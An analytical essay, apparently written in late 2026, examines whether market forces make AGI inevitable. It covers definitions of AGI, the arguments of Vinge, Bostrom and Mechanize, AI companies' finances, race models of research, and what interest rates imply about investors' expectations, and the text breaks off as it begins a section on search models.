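# Do Market Forces Make AGI Inevitable?

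## The claim that markets make AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a well-educated adult across the full range of cognitive tasks, from reasoning and reading to learning something new and remembering it the following week. This definition follows Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, though there are many competing definitions. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology, but hardly anyone noticed. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with the term independently, and it caught on. By March 2026, companies with a combined value of more than $1 trillion said they were racing to build AGI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*.

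According to one popular argument, someone will build AGI, whatever anyone now chooses, because markets will reward it. This inevitability claim relies on market forces, meaning the pull of expected profit and the pressure of competition on firms and investors. Its proponents reason that a machine able to do any desk job would be worth an enormous amount of money, so if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. The claim is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter. Critics reply that the prospect of profit cannot produce a discovery that science does not yet allow, and that the market may pay for something other than AGI.

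Leaders of AI companies often write as if AGI were inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, finds that both present AGI as the natural destination of human progress. Altman describes a path from people melting sand to machines that create better machines, "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Including human will seems at odds with presenting AGI as destiny, because it suggests that the outcome depends partly on what people choose to do.

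### What "inevitable" can mean

People use "inevitable" for at least four different claims about AGI. The weakest is that AGI is possible, meaning that nothing in physics or the nature of thought rules it out. A stronger claim is that AGI is likely, usually by some date. A third, stronger still, is that someone will certainly build AGI eventually, however the next few decades go. The strongest is that AGI is certain soon, within perhaps ten or twenty years.

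Most forecasts from people in the field are claims about what is likely. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. This record is a good reason to raise the odds of AGI arriving soon, but it doesn't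 make AGI certain, because a run of fast progress cannot rule out a later obstacle.

AGI could also be very likely without being inevitable. Someone might put the odds of AGI at 99 percent because they expect companies to choose to build it and governments to choose to let them, and still think that different choices could prevent it. The inevitability claim is that AGI would be built even if people chose differently. So strong evidence that AGI is coming quickly does not establish the claim without further evidence that people could not have stopped it.

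The claims also differ in whether waiting can show them to be wrong. A prediction of AGI by 2030 fails if no one has built it by January 1, 2031, but a prediction that AGI will arrive "eventually" sets no deadline.

### Vinge, Bostrom and Mechanize

The argument from competition goes back at least to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge predicted a technological singularity in 1983, but Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that he first appealed to competitive advantage ten years later, in a paper he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In that paper, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow. His central claim was that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Vinge argued that work would go on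 even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first.

That sentence is conditional, and the same section of Vinge's paper opens by admitting that the Singularity may never happen. Vinge cites Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine intelligence, then describes a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short. If that minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress could flatten out in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful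 machines and no awakening. Competition has no bearing on which group was right. In Vinge's argument, it supports only the step from "can" to "will", so someone must first establish that the Singularity can happen.

Two further details limit how far Vinge's argument supports the claim that AGI is inevitable. The paper lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge's prediction could therefore come true through the biological route without anyone building AGI. Vinge also writes that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he bases those dates on the trend in computer hardware, not on rivalry between firms and states.

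The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most careful form, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

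Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or some capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though science as a whole continues. A reader can also accept the conjecture but deny its condition, by holding that research will effectively stop before the work is complete. Bostrom considers all three possible, and suggests that someone who likes the general idea might still look for exceptions.

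The conjecture depends surprisingly little on markets. Bostrom reasons that even a neglected capability will eventually be developed, either by some indirect route or because general advances in instruments and understanding will have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Funding changes the order in which capabilities arrive. On this view, a huge financial reward for AGI brings the date forward, and its absence would only delay it. The conjecture is so general that it is vague about time, and a thousand years without AGI would not refute it. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, and that one can accept technology's importance without accepting a strong form of determinism.

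The boldest version of the claim comes from *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilization. In its view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what anyone chooses now. The paper compares humanity to a stream running downhill rather than a ship's captain, since barriers can delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. It cites cases of simultaneous invention and failed attempts to suppress powerful technologies, and argues that human cloning and nuclear power are weaker counterexamples than they look.

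Turning to AI, Barnett and colleagues think competition will defeat many people's hope for tools that assist workers without replacing them. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms on their own. They think the same logic covers nearly every job, and conclude that full automation is inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They also think full automation is desirable.

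All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, which are simulated work tasks that AI developers use to train models to do people's jobs. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company and "help accelerate the inevitable". This is consistent with the authors' view that people can affect the timing. But Mechanize benefits if customers and recruits believe that automation is coming whatever they do, so readers should judge the essay on its reasons and give very little weight to the authors' confidence.

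### The argument in six steps

None of these texts sets out every premise that the inevitability claim needs. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. AGI is feasible: the approaches that people are trying, or will go on to try, can reach it.
2. AGI would be worth a great deal.
3. The prospect of that reward draws money and talent into the search.
4. The search finds whatever insights are still missing.
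5. Developers keep enough of the value to make the effort pay, and AGI itself, rather than something narrower or cheaper, is what earns the money.
6. Nobody stops them.

Vinge acknowledges that he does not prove AGI is feasible. Bostrom's conjecture does not prove it either, because it applies only to what "some possible technology" could deliver. The existence of human brains is decent evidence that general intelligence is physically possible, but whether current methods can produce it in a machine is a separate and harder question. Barnett and colleagues address feasibility only in a subordinate clause, where they say that a machine can in principle perform any task. They spend most of their effort arguing that nobody can stop the technology.

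The step about who keeps the value gets even less attention. Barnett and colleagues argue that automation would be immensely useful and that a country that refused it would fall behind. Those benefits go to the people and countries that use AI, and they don't guarantee profits for its developers. A product can transform its customers' lives while competition among its makers eliminates their profit margins.

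A chain like this can be no stronger than its weakest step, and it is usually weaker. Suppose that $p_1$ is the probability of the first step, $p_2$ the probability of the second given that the first holds, and so on. The probability that the whole chain holds is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6.$$

If every factor is 0.9, then $P$ is about 0.53. If every factor is 0.99, $P$ is about 0.94, which is high but still short of "inevitable", because $P$ is 1 only if every factor is 1.

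This arithmetic can mislead, because anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by splitting the argument for it into enough steps and discounting each one a little. Each factor here is conditional on the earlier steps, and some should be close to 1. If AGI is feasible and immensely valuable, for example, it would be strange if nobody invested in it. More importantly, $P$ is only the probability that AGI arrives through market forces. A government might build AGI for military reasons, or the slow accumulation of knowledge that Bostrom describes might produce it long after investors have given up. The market argument therefore fails if any step does, but AGI might still arrive.

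Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide them by how sure they are. Strong transformationalists regard the transformation as certain, and weak ones regard it as probable. They put Vinge in the strong camp, together with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has called the Singularity humanity's destiny. They put Bostrom in the weak camp because he treats both continued technological development and the feasibility of superintelligence as likely but not guaranteed. Barnett and colleagues wrote too late to be included in the survey, but they clearly belong in the strong camp. Vinge fits there less neatly, since he spends a page on how the Singularity might fail to happen.

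Skeptics can also be weak or strong. Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range predictions and expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such predictions. Fisher and Severini also criticize the skeptics. Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent and rising.

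Fisher and Severini argue that to justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, a transformationalist has to show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that people could recognize it, that history works in much the same way over the long run, and that technology will continue to improve exponentially. The strong version of this belief requires absolute confidence in all of these claims. These requirements seem fair for the claim that AGI is certain to arrive soon, but they are too strict for the claim that it is certain to arrive eventually, since Bostrom's conjecture requires only that research continue, at whatever speed.

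Their most interesting point is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A company or state that thinks AGI is inevitable has a strong reason to get there first. Belief could well have this effect on the steps that depend on people, since it can attract money and persuade governments that trying to stop AGI is pointless, but it cannot make an infeasible approach work.

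### Whether AGI has already arrived

Some prominent people think AGI already exists. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". If they are right, AGI is feasible, and well-funded companies are able to find the missing insights.

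Neither of them tied the claim to a particular definition or test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes. In March, though, Huang had used an eccentric definition that Lex Fridman gave him on his podcast, which was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn reports that in the same conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

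Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied to the September post that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did have one, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes these ties and correctly notes that they do not make Huang's claim false.

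Marcus's own standard has problems too. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up a list of ten things that a well-educated adult can supposedly do. Examples given by Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, arguing that several of the items look more like superintelligence. The charge is fair for the screenplay, at least, since almost no well-educated adult could write one. The video game is a much better test, because ordinary people really do learn unfamiliar things quickly.

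Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that although the models are astounding, by the educated-adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked a model to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it needed three hours of supervision to finish. The example illustrates the gap between ability and reliability, but it can't settle an argument about Astra because the model was GPT-5.6. Halperin's economic reasoning is more relevant. Each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly one point to real interest rates, so if investors believed AI would drive growth of 10 percent a year, those rates would be near 10 percent. They are not, which is evidence about what investors expect from AI but only indirect evidence about what the models can do.

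The best test result in Astra's favour comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which a model must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 percent with the standard software that the test's organizer, ARC Prize, uses for every company's models. Both scores are remarkable for a six-month-old test. ARC Prize nevertheless said it was not claiming AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

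The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarizes an interview in which Legg, who popularized the term AGI, distinguished two levels of it. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, while full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Minimal AGI is a somewhat lower bar than a well-educated adult, but Legg's test for it is severe. The system must pass every typical human task, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak spot. Legg, one of the people best placed to make such a forecast, gave even odds on whether minimal AGI would arrive by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that.

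### How the definition changes what remains to be shown

Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses competing families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychological testing, levels of capability, or how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the result for skill acquisition may need another look. The more durable finding is that the same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and not under another.

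The definition of AGI determines which steps of the inevitability claim still need an argument. If Huang's usage is right, AGI already exists and its feasibility needs no further defence. But the machine that was supposed to motivate the market, one able to do nearly any job, does not exist yet. Proponents would still have to argue that markets make that machine inevitable, and they would need another name for it.

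OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This builds part of the conclusion into the term, because a system that meets it is almost by definition valuable. It also makes it harder to show that such a system is feasible. Barnett and colleagues use an even more demanding standard, full automation, which includes physical work such as cleaning rooms that the educated-adult definition leaves out.

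OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft went furthest, with a clause that defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information that Kahn cites. This makes AGI profitable by definition, but a sufficiently profitable advertising system would also qualify, even if it had no general intelligence.

Other critics think AGI is a confused goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that no system with finite resources could directly match or beat people across enough tasks to count as general. It proposes specialized systems that adapt quickly. If this is right, companies could earn the full economic reward expected from AGI without anyone building it.

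The educated-adult definition measures cognitive ability separately from economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of a total score, and found that GPT-4 reached 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The researchers say they are measuring "human-level AI", not "economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. GPT-5 attracted many paying customers despite its zero on memory storage, while a system that scored 100 percent might cost more to run than the people it could replace.

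## How the expected reward turns into research spending

The best-supported part of the inevitability claim is that AGI would be worth a great deal and that this expected reward draws money into research. How much it would be worth is far less clear, because that depends mostly on two numbers nobody knows.

### What AGI would be worth

Most estimates of the reward from AGI start from the world's wage bill. Keep the Future Human, an online essay critical of the race to AGI, argues that companies want AGI rather than ordinary AI because AGI could replace workers one for one. Labour costs make up a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so a company that captured even a fraction of that spending would take in trillions of dollars a year.

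Somewhat better figures exist. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2025) put world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion, and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that workers, including the self-employed, receive about 52 percent of world income. Together these imply labour income of roughly $60 trillion a year. Call this $L$. Let $a$ be the share of paid work, measured by what it costs, that AI takes over, and let $d$ be the share of the resulting saving that customers pay to AI developers. The developers' yearly revenue is then

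$$R = L \times a \times d.$$

| Share of work automated | Developers receive 2% of the saving | Developers receive 10% | Developers receive 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60 billion | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| 20% | $240 billion | $1.2 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| 50% | $600 billion | $3 trillion | $9 trillion |

The largest answer is 150 times the smallest, and none of these assumptions is absurd. The share of work automated depends on how reliable the machines are and how quickly employers reorganize around them. The share paid to developers depends on how hard they compete with one another, and strong competition could make it very small. The formula also holds the wage bill fixed, which can't be right for the bottom row. If machines did half of all paid work, the price of that work would fall sharply, and total output would probably grow a lot.

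Even so, a reward of this size can justify heavy spending by someone who thinks AGI is unlikely. Suppose a company that built AGI would earn $1 trillion a year in profit, forever, after a ten-year wait. At a discount rate of 10 percent, those profits would be worth about $3.9 trillion today. A 1 percent chance of earning them is worth $39 billion, and a 10 percent chance is worth $390 billion. So when companies spend heavily on AGI, they show that they think the odds justify the investment, but those odds could still be quite low.

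### Evidence that bigger markets attract more invention

Economists have long argued that rewards steer research. Demand-pull theory holds that the size of a market determines how much effort people put into inventing for it, and therefore what they invent. The economist Jacob Schmookler assembled the classic evidence in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) by comparing patents on capital goods with investment in the industries that used them. In railroads, equipment patents rose and fell with equipment purchases over roughly a century. Across industries, the number of patents was close to proportional to investment.

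This correlation could also arise because good inventions give people a reason to invest. Schmookler answered that investment usually changed direction first and patents followed. He also studied the histories of more than 900 important inventions in farming, papermaking, petroleum refining and railroading, and found no clear case in which a scientific discovery had prompted the inventor. When the records mentioned a stimulus, it was usually an expensive problem or a chance to make money.

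However, most of these inventors were improving technologies that already worked. A patent count also gives a slightly better rail joint the same weight as a new kind of engine. Schmookler's evidence is therefore much stronger on how demand directs effort within an established technology than on whether demand can create a new one.

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn separated cause from effect more cleanly by studying new drugs in the United States between 1970 and 2000, when the baby-boom generation was moving from youth into middle age. Because people of different ages take different drugs, this shift enlarged the market for some categories of drugs and shrank it for others. Drug companies could not have caused the shift, since the births had taken place decades earlier. Acemoglu and Linn used survey data on drug use by age to calculate how the potential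 market for each category changed, then counted the new drugs that entered it. They estimated that a 1 percent larger market attracted 4 to 6 percent more new drugs.

That is a very large response, and later work found a much smaller one. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues used sales data from many countries and estimated that a market 1 percent larger brings only about 0.23 percent more new drugs. At that rate, doubling a market would produce about 17 percent more. Both studies find that larger markets attract more invention, but their estimates of the effect differ by a factor of about twenty. Predictions of how much a large expected reward will speed up AGI should be similarly uncertain.

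### Why a race can draw in too much money

When several companies compete for one prize, they can spend more than the prize justifies. Glenn Loury explained why in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In his model, each firm pays for a research project with some hazard rate, which is its chance per year of succeeding if the goal is feasible and nobody has reached it yet. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

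Here is a simplified version. Suppose $n$ firms enter, each pays $F$ at the start, and each project has the same hazard rate $h$. If the prize is worth $V$ when someone wins it and firms discount the future at rate $r$, each firm's chance at the prize is worth

$$\frac{V h}{r + n h}$$

before subtracting its costs. New firms keep entering for as long as this exceeds $F$.

Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, entry costs $100 billion, and each firm's hazard rate and the discount rate are both 5 percent a year. A lone firm's chance at the prize would be worth $500 billion, so more firms enter. Entry stops at nine firms, when each firm's chance is worth the $100 billion it costs to enter. Together they spend $900 billion, which equals the expected present value of the prize with nine firms pursuing it, so their combined expected profit is zero.

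Two firms would have been best for society in this example. They would spend $200 billion and produce an expected $667 billion, though the average wait would be ten years rather than a little over two. The ninth firm adds only about $11 billion to the expected total, because most of its chance of winning is taken from the other eight. No firm counts its rivals' loss as a cost. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz likewise showed in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) that competition can push research faster than is socially useful.

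The result depends on the winner's prize equaling the benefit to society. If society would gain ten times as much as the winner, nine firms would be about the right number. If haste makes a dangerous accident more likely, even two firms could be too many. Unlike the firms in Loury's race, AI companies also earn revenue along the way, and a runner-up can still have a good business.

Race models support the inevitability claim by explaining why a company might keep spending even though everyone would be better off with less duplication. But they also imply a limit on that spending. When nine firms enter, the tenth stays out because its chance of winning is worth less than the cost of trying, and fewer than nine will enter if the prize shrinks or the goal begins to look harder. The models also assume a hazard rate above zero, so they cannot show that the goal is feasible.

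### Who is paying for AI in late 2026

Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion in combined capital expenditure that year, mostly on chips and data centres. Much of this money goes to Nvidia. According to Roytburg, Nvidia took in $96 billion in the quarter it reported in August, 106 percent more than a year earlier, and expected $108 billion in the next quarter.

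Only part of this is research spending. The same data centres that train new models also answer customers' questions, and the price of a chip includes a very large profit margin for its maker. Before Nvidia's August results, analysts expected the company to make at least $51.5 billion in net income on $92 billion of sales (Parekh, 2026, *‘The World on its Shoulders’ in AI. Nvidia’s Mega Week. ARD #147*). On those figures, more than half of what customers pay Nvidia would be profit. Doubling AI spending can therefore buy much less than twice as much research.

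Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of an AI developer's finances. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The operating loss was $567 million, so sales of current products covered about 97 percent of operating costs. The company also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of whether the business covers its costs, because most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that lenders can exchange for shares.

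Customers pay for Anthropic's existing models, so the popular picture of AI companies spending investors' money in the hope of AGI is mostly wrong, at least for Anthropic's current operations. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly more than the smallest figure in the table of AGI's possible value. The company earns this from models that most people do not regard as AGI.

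Anthropic's future looks much less secure. Fortune also reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mainly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the present rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $90 billion a year, roughly a third more than its current annual revenue. Anthropic can meet them only if sales keep growing quickly or outsiders supply the difference. Quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. Even that pace would make revenue nearly five times as large after four more quarters, but very few companies have sustained anything close to it.

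The large technology firms have other sources of money, such as advertising, cloud computing and online shopping. In 龙's summary of his views, *知名科技投资人Gavin Baker谈AI暴跌*, the technology investor Gavin Baker pointed out that operating cash flow at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was growing by 32 percent a year in mid-2026. Baker estimated that if the big data-centre owners could rent out their computing power at current prices, their cash flow would be about $2 trillion instead of the roughly $1.3 trillion analysts expected, removing the need for about $700 billion of borrowing. Baker invests in the sector and was explaining why a sell-off was mistaken, so his estimate is probably optimistic. It also shows how much the build-out may need to borrow if those prices fall.

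Some of the financing comes from the companies that sell the equipment. Parekh describes a $500 billion AI financing framework that Nvidia agreed with six Wall Street firms in August, under which Nvidia guarantees up to a quarter of some deals. Such guarantees make lenders more willing to finance data centres full of Nvidia's chips. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would lose sales and have to honour its guarantees at the same time.

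### What could stop the spending from growing

The July 2026 sell-off gives some idea of how quickly investors can change their minds. Baker put the fall in AI shares that month at 40 to 60 percent and blamed a series of worrying stories, including Meta's plan to rent out some of its computing power, which investors took as a sign that it had bought too much, and the release of strong Chinese models that anyone could download. Baker found no sign of weakness in the business itself, and noted that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen by at least half. Higher rents benefit chip owners at the expense of companies that rent. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts.

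Baker took one danger seriously, the rising cost of credit. Meta had just sold bonds on much worse terms than expected, and insuring technology companies' debt had generally become more expensive. 许 (2026) reports in *AI交易和高利率，下半年必须有一个先死？* that the strategist David Woo thought AI investment and high interest rates were in direct conflict. The AI boom was contributing to strong economic activity, which was pushing up real interest rates, and those higher rates threatened the boom. Woo expected one or the other to give way in the second half of 2026. By the third quarter Anthropic was still growing and the build-out was still under way, so the break did not come immediately. In *The AI boom is not a bubble*, the economist Nouriel Roubini, a well-known pessimist about financial markets, argues that warnings of a collapse in technology valuations are misplaced.

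Companies that pay for research out of sales can continue through a bad year on the stock market, but those that borrow against sales they hope to make may have to stop, even if a breakthrough is close. Lenders care about whether revenue over the next few years will cover the interest, so the prospect of AGI in 2040 does little to help a company refinance its debt in 2028.

### What interest rates imply about investors' beliefs

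If investors expected AGI to transform the economy soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 essay and developed it the same year in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher real rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, which should push real rates up too.

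In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g,$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Halperin's one-for-one link between growth and real rates amounts to setting $\gamma$ at 1.

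The paper tests the idea against inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, whose yields measure real rates directly. Higher real yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. The authors acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational and that its data points overlap, since the decades after 2001 and 2002, for example, share nine years. They also added professional forecasters' inflation forecasts for 89 countries, and again found that higher expected growth was associated with higher real rates.

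In a 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since the essay, and Roytburg puts the increase since 2021 at three to four percentage points. In September 2026, however, Halperin still considered rates far too low for investors to be expecting an AI-driven boom.

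Low interest rates are weaker evidence against a small chance of explosive growth than this reasoning might suggest. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, there is no risk of extinction, and $\gamma$ is 1. Growth of 2 percent then gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31 percent. If investors were certain that explosive growth would begin in 20 years, a 30-year bond would yield about 12.3 percent a year. If they thought the chance was 50 percent, it would yield about 5.1 percent, and at 10 percent it would yield only 3.3 percent. The last figure is close to the ordinary 3 percent because people in the explosive future would be so rich that the bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to them, so its price would depend almost entirely on its value in the ordinary future.

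Real rates are therefore decent evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within a few decades, but investors could still think it has a 10 percent chance of happening. They might also expect AGI but think it will be too expensive, or spread too slowly, to raise growth to anything like 30 percent a year.

Several economists doubt that the link between growth and interest rates is reliable enough to support even this much. In Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn notes that the link is clear in a simple textbook model, but that a 2016 study by James Hamilton and colleagues casts doubt on it in the historical data. Chow and colleagues would reply that much of the older research guessed at expected inflation from past inflation, and so measured real rates badly. Their bond data are better but cover only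 a few decades, none of which saw anything like explosive growth.

Another objection is that AI might make people save more. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth can mean better goods as well as more goods. If a dollar will buy something far better in twenty years, such as a cure for a disease that is untreatable today, a sensible person might save it until then, which would lower real interest rates. The investment firm PIMCO suggests two other reasons rates could fall over the medium term. Uncertainty about AI could lead people to save as a precaution, and faster growth could improve governments' finances.

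*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) provides some evidence on how AI news moves interest rates. It examines the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. By many estimates, this rate has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. To see whether AI was responsible, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates of the natural rate over three-day windows around the release of important AI models. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, when they should have risen if investors had been raising their growth forecasts with each release.

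The fall doesn't fit the simple version of the interest-rate test, but it has more than one possible explanation. AI may lower real rates, as Decker and PIMCO think possible. Investors may have expected slightly more from each new model than they got. Some of the reaction could also have come before the windows opened, because news leaks. Christensen and Rudebusch warn that the sample is short and that they may have picked some of the wrong events. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and they call the rest a puzzle.

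AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting AGI, because data centres take a lot of capital to build and companies competing for it bid up its price. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, finds that this is already happening in the United States, though weaker investment in housing has offset it for now. If real rates climb further, it will be hard to tell whether investors expect explosive growth or companies are just borrowing heavily to build data centres.

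### How belief in inevitability attracts capital

Investors can fund AGI without believing it is certain, but some may invest more if they do. In the example of a $1 trillion yearly profit, an investor who raises their estimate of the chance of success from 1 percent to 10 percent can justify spending ten times as much, even if no one has learned anything new about how to build AGI.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks that AI companies exploit this. It argues that claims that AGI is close are central to how the companies attract investment, and that these claims sustain spending on the computing infrastructure the largest firms depend on. It also argues that governments can use the idea that someone else will build AGI anyway as an excuse to do nothing. According to the institute, warnings of catastrophe can have the same effect as boasts, because both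 depict AI as immensely powerful.

It is hard to tell how much of the money this explains. Companies benefit from talk of AGI, but someone who had never heard the term might still have wanted to invest in a business whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year. The AI Now Institute published its argument in 2025, when the industry's revenue was much smaller and investment depended more on promises. Promises probably matter most now for commitments that current sales cannot cover.

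Fisher and Severini describe a different route, through rivalry. They propose adding a "competition explosion" to the explosions of intelligence and speed that earlier writers on the Singularity described. Each company's spending in the race to be first gives its rivals another reason to believe that AGI is coming. Fisher and Severini argue that admitting how hard it is to be confident about AGI would leave governments and companies more room to decide for themselves what to build.

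Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, though, because believing that AGI is inevitable can also discourage investment. Someone who is sure that a competitor will build AGI first has good reason to save their money or buy shares in the competitor. Firms race when they believe that AGI is coming and that the winner is still undecided. In Loury's model, nine firms would enter on those terms, but a tenth would not, even if it were certain that one of the nine would succeed.

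Investors can also lose faith in AGI faster than a company can cancel its contracts. Confidence in AI has collapsed before, and most of the funding disappeared with it. Today's developers have far more customers than their predecessors did, which should protect part of their research budgets if investors do lose faith. But Anthropic's customers would have to spend far more than they do now to pay for $895 billion of commitments.

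## Why more spending raises the chance of discovery but cannot guarantee it

Research success depends on whether the methods people are trying can reach the goal, and on how fast they search. More spending speeds up the search, but it doesn't help if those methods cannot reach the goal. Economists have modeled these two factors separately, which gives a fairly precise idea of how much a larger reward can improve the chance of success.

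### A search that might have nothing to find

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) provides the standard model. Each player divides their effort between a slot machine, or "bandit", that pays a known, steady amount and a risky one that either pays out at random moments or never pays. One of the paper's examples is an oil company deciding how much to spend exploring a new site that may be barren. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) adapts the model to a prize for an innovation that may be infeasible, and this version fits AGI better.

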